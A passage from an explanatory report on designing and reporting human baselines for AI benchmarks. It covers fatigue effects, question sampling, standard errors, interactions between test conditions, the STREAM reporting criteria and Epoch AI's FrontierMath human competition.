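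These effects are tiny for the average child. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, testing an hour later in the day lowers the score by about 0.2 points and a break raises it by about 0.3. The effects were larger for low-scoring children. At the 10th percentile, each later hour lowered scores by 1.3% of a standard deviation and a break raised them by 2.7%, while breaks made no difference for the highest scorers. The children were tired from the school day, not from the test itself, so the study is better evidence about when to test people than about how long to test them.

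Researchers have since questioned the data in some of Gino's other papers. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors report who handled the data in their joint work, Sievertsen says that only he had access to the Danish data and that Gino took no part in the analysis.

The Danish and SAT results conflict less than they seem to. An effect as small as the Danish one could easily go undetected in a study of 239 people, especially if a bonus made them try harder. The position effects in PISA and the Brazilian admission exam are harder to reconcile with the SAT result. People who expect a long session may pace themselves, or the SAT students may have been unusually motivated, though the Brazilian students presumably also wanted to get into college. For people who start at 73%, the estimates of g from PISA and the medical students imply that a 60-question session lowers the average score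 by between 1 and 6 points.

Researchers can reduce the loss cheaply. For its five-hour test, *AwarenessBench* advised participants to take a break every 60 to 90 minutes, preferably between parts. It paid them $70 if their answers passed the quality checks. A bonus for correct answers, like the one in the SAT study, might have given them more reason to keep trying in the fifth hour.

If researchers can't avoid fatigue, they can spread its effects evenly. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant rated 620 answers from ten models, which took about 60 hours in total. The researchers told participants to rate no more than 60 answers per session and ordered the answers so that fatigue would affect every model and question equally. This keeps fatigue from favouring one model, though it doesn't make ratings made while tired more accurate.

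For claims about very tiring work, researchers should let participants get tired, as Cowley and colleagues accept. Sessions should then last as long as a real shift, with the same breaks. For other claims, sessions should be short, and each person should get the questions in a different random order, which Cowley and colleagues also recommend.

### Which questions people get

The simplest way to subsample items is to draw questions at random from the whole benchmark. A random sample isn't biased towards easy or hard questions, but a small one can contain too many of either by chance.

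Stratified sampling reduces this risk by dividing the benchmark into groups and drawing questions from each. *RAIL* (2026), a test of what models can understand from sound, has about 6,000 questions covering 32 abilities. The researchers drew 20 questions at random for each ability, for a total of 640 for people to answer.

Sampling the same number of questions from every group can distort the overall score if the groups differ in size. Suppose a benchmark has 800 easy questions, on which people get 90%, and 200 hard ones, on which they get 40%. They would score 80% on the whole benchmark but 65% on a sample of ten easy and ten hard questions. The researcher can correct this by giving the average score on the easy questions 80% of the weight and the average on the hard ones 20%.

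*MMPB* sampled subjects instead of individual questions. It used the questions about two people, an animal, an object and a character, all chosen at random from the benchmark. If one of the two people was easy to recognise, many of the questions about that person would be easier. A hundred questions about five subjects can therefore provide less information than a hundred questions about a hundred subjects.

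Researchers can also match questions to people's expertise, as in the virology test described earlier. Suppose a benchmark covers ten fields equally, and each of ten specialists gets 80% in their own field and 30% in the others. If they answer only questions from their own fields, the human baseline is 80%. If each takes the whole test, it is 35%. The 80% is the right figure for a team that sends every question to the right specialist, but no single person in the example could score that on the whole test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to disclose when they graded people only on questions that matched their expertise.

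### How uncertain a small sample is

If people get a share p of n randomly chosen questions right, the usual formula for the standard error is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 75% on 20 questions, like the human score on LongReasonArena, has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. With 80 questions it would be about 5 points, because halving the error takes four times as many questions.

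The formula treats every answer as independent. In practice, one person usually gives many answers, and several people often share the same questions. If a researcher happens to recruit an unusually able person, all of that person's answers raise the baseline. If the researcher happens to draw an easy question, everyone who gets it is more likely to be right. A better approximation is

standard error = √(Q² / q + P² / m + R² / a)

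where q is the number of different questions, m the number of people and a the total number of answers. Q measures how much questions differ in difficulty, P how much people differ in ability and R the remaining variation between single answers.

Suppose Q is 25 points, P is 10 and R is 34, which fits an average score of 75%. A researcher limited to 100 answers could collect them in several ways.

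| Where the 100 answers come from | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 people, each with a different question | 4.3 points |
| 5 people, each with 20 different questions | 6.1 points |
| 5 people, all with the same 20 questions | 7.9 points |
| One person with 100 questions | 10.9 points |

Each design provides 100 answers, but the last has two and a half times the standard error of the first. The last design could still measure that one person well, because the person's ability would no longer count as a source of error. The error matters when the researcher reports the result as a score for people in general. If one person answered only 20 questions, the standard error would be about 14 points instead of 10.

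Scoring the model on the same questions as people removes some of the uncertainty from a comparison. Suppose people get 75% on a sample of 20 questions, and the model gets 85% on that sample but 70% on the full benchmark. The sample was probably easier than the rest, and people are 10 points behind on it, although comparing their score with the model's full benchmark score would put them 5 points ahead. *RAIL* recalculated the models' scores on the same 640 questions that people had received and combined the results for the different abilities in the same way.

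The remaining error can be large. Giving humans and models the same questions corrects for an easy or hard sample only if the same questions tend to be hard for both, and it doesn't reduce the error from testing too few people.

### Leaving out the questions people find too hard

Cowley and colleagues suggest screening out trials that may be too difficult or frustrating, because people who get discouraged may stop paying attention. Screening can improve the quality of the answers, but it can bias the comparison if researchers apply the result to the original benchmark.

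Suppose a test has 100 questions, and people have a 90% chance of answering each question in one half correctly and a 30% chance for each question in the other half, so they average 60%. A researcher gives the test to one person, who gets 45 of the easier questions and 15 of the harder ones right. The researcher keeps those 60 questions and drops the other 40.

If the researcher uses the same person's answers as the human baseline, the score is 100%, as it would be for the experts on GPQA Diamond. New people would get 75% on the 60 questions, since three-quarters of them are now easy. Testing new people removes some of the bias, but they would still score 15 points higher than on the full test.

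A model with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly would be 10 points ahead of people on the full test and 5 points behind them on the selected questions. Giving both sides the same questions doesn't remove this bias, because the researcher chose questions that are easy for people. Benchmark makers create the opposite bias when they remove questions that models can answer, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam.

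Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing questions before seeing any answers, or by removing only questions with faults unrelated to who got them right, such as a wrong answer key. If very hard questions would discourage people, researchers could mix them with easy ones or give each person only a few.

### Spreading the whole test over many people

A group of people can cover a whole benchmark together even if none of them can answer all of it. For example, a researcher could divide 100 questions into four blocks of 25 and give each block to a different group.

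| Group | First half of the session | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block A | Block B |
| 2 | Block B | Block C |
| 3 | Block C | Block D |
| 4 | Block D | Block A |

Each person answers only 50 questions, but the study covers all 100. Every block comes first for one group and second for another, so no block seems harder just because people were tired when they reached it. If people average 73% in the first half of the session and 67% in the second, the overall baseline is 70%, which still includes the effect of fatigue. To measure how people perform when fresh, a researcher can use the first-half answers alone, because they also cover all four blocks.

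PISA used a larger version of this design in 2009. The full set of 218 questions would have taken a student six and a half hours, so the organisers divided it into 13 half-hour blocks and gave each student a booklet of four blocks. Across the 13 standard booklets, every block appeared once in each of the four positions, and every pair of blocks appeared together in exactly one booklet. Educational researchers call this approach multiple matrix sampling. *Modeling Item Position Effects Using Generalized Linear Mixed Models* warns that position effects can seriously bias the results of such designs if researchers don't control for them.

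*RAIL* used random assignment to similar effect. Each of its 24 participants answered 100 of the 640 questions in a random order, and every question received two to five answers. That can be enough to estimate an average over hundreds of questions, but it gives only a rough human score for any one of them. With three answers, for example, the score can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

Cowley and colleagues instead collected answers from 50 people on each of 200 trials. On a trial that half of people get right, the standard error is then about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to show which trials people find hard. But this meant testing people on only a small part of the possible trials. The researchers extended their main finding to the rest because it was so clear in the 200.

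When each participant answers only some of the questions, the results can't show how well any one person would do on the whole test. The average is enough to claim that a model scores higher than typical people. To claim that it beats the best person, a researcher would have to find the strongest participants and bring them back for many more questions, over several days if necessary.

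## Reporting and adjusting for conditions that were not matched

A researcher who learns that people had too little time or the wrong tools often can't afford to test them again. The researcher can instead correct the published score by estimating how much each missing condition would have added. Earlier sections gave rough sizes for many of these effects. Adding a few points for references and a few more for extra time can still give the wrong total, even if each estimate is right, because the value of one condition depends on the others.

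### Why the effects don't add up

For the hypothetical bookkeepers in the first section, the handbook added 5 points when they had one minute per question and 15 points when they had five. The difference between those gains is the interaction between time and references. It can be calculated from four scores:

interaction = both − time only − references only + neither

For the bookkeepers, the interaction is 86 − 71 − 63 + 58, or 10 points. It is positive because looking things up takes time. Adding the separate effects gives the combined effect only if the interaction is zero.

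Effects measured in percentage points also shrink as scores approach 100%. On the log-odds scale from the previous section, an improvement of 1 raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 90% only to 96%. Adding a 23-point gain measured on a hard test to a score of 90% would give an impossible 113%.

### Time and access to a chatbot

Extra help can also make time less valuable. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people from Prolific either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay. In pilot tests without a limit, people had taken about 20 minutes. Participants played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. They worked from seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy.

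Some people could use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout the task, and others only in the first third, only in the last third or not at all. The chatbot had the seven documents but no internet access. An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness. It lost a point for each invented fact, repeated argument or writing error. A language model scored the essays, and one of the researchers checked its scores on 100 participants' essays.

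| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |

Extra time added 3.01 points without the chatbot but only 1.22 with constant access to it, an interaction of about −1.8 points. People with neither scored 2.75, and the chatbot alone added 0.74. Adding both separate effects to 2.75 would predict a score of 6.50 for people who had both, but they scored 4.71.

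The chatbot probably replaced some of the work that people would otherwise have done in the extra 20 minutes. People without it made about two more arguments of their own when they had more time, but for people with constant access, more time hardly changed the number of arguments that hadn't also appeared in the chatbot's replies. People with constant access also opened fewer documents while they wrote.

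The interaction is significant across the eight groups (F(3, 381) = 6.39, p < 0.001), but the differences between groups with the same time limit are less certain. With 10 minutes, the only significant differences in essay scores were between people who had the chatbot from the start and those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly. The experiment therefore supports the claim that extra time helped less when people had the chatbot from the start. It gives weaker evidence that the chatbot made the 30-minute essays worse, although people with constant access remembered significantly less of the documents than those without it.

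Zhi and colleagues assigned the kinds of access at random, but their description is less clear about whether they did the same for the time limits. The 30-minute groups received $8 for a study of about 40 minutes, and the 10-minute groups received $4 for one of about 20 minutes. If people knew this when they signed up, those who chose the longer study may have been more patient. The −1.8 also comes from one task and an old model, so it would be a mistake to use it to correct results from other tests.

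### Designs that isolate a condition

To measure the effect of a condition, a researcher has to change it and keep everything else the same. CAMELYON16 couldn't isolate the effect of time, for example, because the pathologist with 30 hours also read the slides in a different format.

Researchers can test the same people under both conditions. Half take a closed-book test first and half an open-book test, then they switch and answer different questions. This compares each person with themselves, so the estimated effect depends much less on how able the recruits happen to be. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and people's scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.8, testing ten people twice measures the effect as precisely as testing 100 people once, in two groups of 50. However, ten people may still be a poor sample of the profession.

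The weakness of this design is that the first test can affect the second. Varying the order balances out ordinary practice, but people who start with the handbook may remember what they looked up and use it in the closed-book test, which would make the handbook seem less useful than it is. The design is also unsuitable for a test like ARC-AGI-3, because each game is new to participants only the first time they play it.

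Randomly assigning different people to each condition avoids this problem, since everyone takes the test once. This design shows the condition's average effect but not which individuals benefit, and it needs more people. Measuring how two conditions interact requires four groups, one for each combination. With groups of equal size, the interaction has twice the standard error of either condition's average effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many people.

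A third design records scores at several times, for instance by saving everyone's work after 10, 20 and 30 minutes. One group of people then provides several points on the speed–accuracy curve. However, early scores from a long session tend to understate what people could do in a short one, because someone who expects to have 30 minutes may spend the first 10 reading and not start writing until later.

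Saved work can also be hard to interpret if another condition changes during the session. Zhi and colleagues saved the essays of people with late access just before the chatbot became available. In the 10-minute version, these people added an average of 0.68 arguments after that point. To find out how many came from the chatbot, one would need to know how many arguments people without it added in roughly the last three minutes.

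### What STREAM asks of a human baseline

Researchers who can't run such experiments can at least describe the conditions fully. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, has three criteria for human baselines, each with a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit.

| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | How many there were and their qualifications | How they were recruited, including likely sources of bias |
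| Results | A suitable summary, such as the average score | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary and any important differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | The time allowed and the resources available | How people were motivated and how long they spent on a typical question |

The developer has to include all this in its own report on the model, even if another organisation tested the people. If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another way to interpret the model's score.

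Time allowed and time spent are worth distinguishing because they can differ greatly. The physicians in Microsoft's diagnostic study had no time limit but spent under 12 minutes on each case. STREAM's sample wording covers both. Its fictional experts have eight hours, a limit based on a pilot with three other experts, and take an average of 7.5 minutes per question. They can use the internet but not AI assistants, and they earn $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores.

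STREAM warns that if researchers don't get people's best performance, the human baseline may be too low and make the model seem riskier than it is. Suppose a developer adds safeguards when a model scores higher than the average expert. Experts with eight hours and the internet would average 62%, but the developer tests them for one hour without references and they average 45%. A model that scores 52% then appears to beat the average expert, although it is 10 points below what experts would score with ordinary resources. The developer might restrict the model unnecessarily and make it less useful to legitimate researchers.

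Evaluators may prefer to overestimate risk, for the reasons given in the section on elicitation, but a rushed baseline exaggerates the risk by an unknown amount, unlike a deliberate safety margin. Unmatched conditions can also make the model look safer than it is, for example if only the experts get questions chosen to suit their specialties.

STREAM is a standard for assessing how well developers report an evaluation, not how good the evaluation is. A developer could therefore get full credit for a rushed human baseline by describing it accurately. The standard also requires developers to report the model's results under alternative test conditions, or to state that they didn't test any. It has no similar requirement for human results, so a report could meet the standard with several scores for the model and only one for humans.

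### The FrontierMath competition

FrontierMath is a benchmark that had about 300 original mathematics problems in 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* invited mathematicians to Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025 to set a human baseline. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports the results and shows how much a score can change with adjustments.

About 40 people took part, in eight teams of four or five. They were exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, and many had or were working towards a graduate degree. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Participants could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. Everyone was guaranteed $150, with prizes of up to $1,000 for the best teams.

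Seven problems were meant to be accessible to able undergraduates. The other 16 were research-level problems in four subjects, chosen to suit the experts present. Epoch AI selected problems this way to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, since a model's knowledge covers far more of mathematics than any person's.

The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems and averaged 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at medium reasoning effort and with one attempt per problem, solved five of the 23, or 22%. Its lead over the average team was less than one problem, and with so few problems its score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

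None of the teams had an expert in all four advanced subjects, so the average probably understates what a fully staffed team could do. Epoch AI therefore also counted the problems that at least one team solved, which came to eight of the 23, or 35%. It considers this figure too optimistic, because it is similar to giving people eight attempts at each problem and counting the best one. It estimates human performance on these problems at 20% to 30%.

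Best-of-eight can inflate a score much more than it did here. If every team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, at least one team would have solved about 81% of them. Together the teams solved only 35%, so they mostly solved the same problems. A team with more experts or more time might have solved some of the 15 problems that nobody solved, so 35% isn't a firm upper limit for people.

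The matching figure for the model would be the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts. Epoch AI later did something similar for *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, using 32 runs of GPT-5, a newer model, to see how many problems it could ever solve.

**Reweighting by difficulty.** The competition had a larger share of very hard problems than the full benchmark, which Epoch AI divided into three tiers.

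| Tier | Problems in the competition | Share of the competition | Share of the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, about undergraduate level | 4 | 17% | 20% |
| 2, about graduate level | 3 | 13% | 40% |
| 3, about research level | 16 | 70% | 40% |

Epoch AI calculated the score for each tier separately and weighted it by that tier's share of the full benchmark:

adjusted score = 0.2 × Tier 1 + 0.4 × Tier 2 + 0.4 × Tier 3

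The adjustment raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30% and the teams' combined score from 35% to 52%. Epoch AI concluded that the most informative human baseline for FrontierMath is between 30% and 50%.

The adjustment makes three Tier 2 problems count for 40% of the score. Each is worth 13.3 points, compared with 5 for a Tier 1 problem and 2.5 for a research-level Tier 3 problem. Solving one more or one fewer Tier 2 problem could therefore change a team's score by more than solving five Tier 3 problems would.

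Epoch AI also tested the method on o4-mini, whose score on the full benchmark it already knew. Reweighting the competition result predicts about 37%, but the model had scored 19%. Given the weights, the only combination of five solved problems that gives 37% is one from Tier 1, two from Tier 2 and two from Tier 3. With one fewer Tier 2 problem solved, the prediction would have been 23%. Epoch AI doubts the adjustment for this reason, and suggests that the easier problems in the competition may have been easier than others in the same tiers.

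Adjusting only the human score would reverse the result. The average team's adjusted 30% is 11 points above the model's measured 19%, but 7 points below the model's adjusted 37%. If the method overestimated people's scores by the same proportion as the model's, the human range would fall from 30–52% to about 15–27%. That correction is also a guess, since problems that were unusually easy for o4-mini may not have been for people.

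The 30% to 50% range is better understood as an estimate for teams with suitable experts for every problem. The full benchmark covers subjects that these teams' experts didn't know, so even a perfect adjustment for difficulty wouldn't show how the teams would do on it.

Epoch AI acknowledges that people might have done much better with more time, but it doesn't estimate by how much. Teams had less than 12 minutes per problem if they worked on one at a time, or a little under an hour of one person's time per problem if the members split up. Participants who answered a survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. Time may therefore have mattered more than either condition that Epoch AI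 adjusted for. More time would probably also have made internet access more useful, so the combined effect of the two might differ from the sum of separate corrections.

In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the three tiers and removed five. The competition used the earlier version, so some correct answers from people or the model may have been marked wrong. Rescoring the original answers to the 23 problems with the corrected key would be more reliable than another percentage adjustment.

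| Figure | People | o4-mini | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team, 23 problems | 19% | 22% | Measured |
| At least one of eight teams, 23 problems | 35% | No matching figure | Measured |
| Epoch AI's view of human performance on the 23 problems | 20–30% | 22% | Judgement for people, measured for the model |
| Reweighted to the full benchmark | 30–52% | 37% | Calculated |
| Full benchmark | Not tested | 19% | Measured |

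o4-mini is now an old model, and by September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI in math* had GPT-6 Astra leading on mathematics benchmarks. The human scores can still be useful for comparison with newer models, but only if those models take the same 23 problems.

### Stating the result as a range

A range is more informative than a single human score if each end is a measured score reported alongside its conditions. The bookkeepers' range would run from 58% (one minute per question, no handbook) to 86% (five minutes per question, with a handbook), which includes the model's 74%.

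This range differs from a confidence interval because testing more bookkeepers would make each of the two scores more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together. Estimates for conditions that nobody tested belong in a separate sentence, along with their assumptions.

For FrontierMath, the comparison could read: "In March 2025, eight teams of four or five people had 4.5 hours to work on 23 selected problems, with internet access but no generative AI. Individual teams solved 13% to 26% of the problems, and together they solved 35%. The model o4-mini solved 22% with one attempt per problem."
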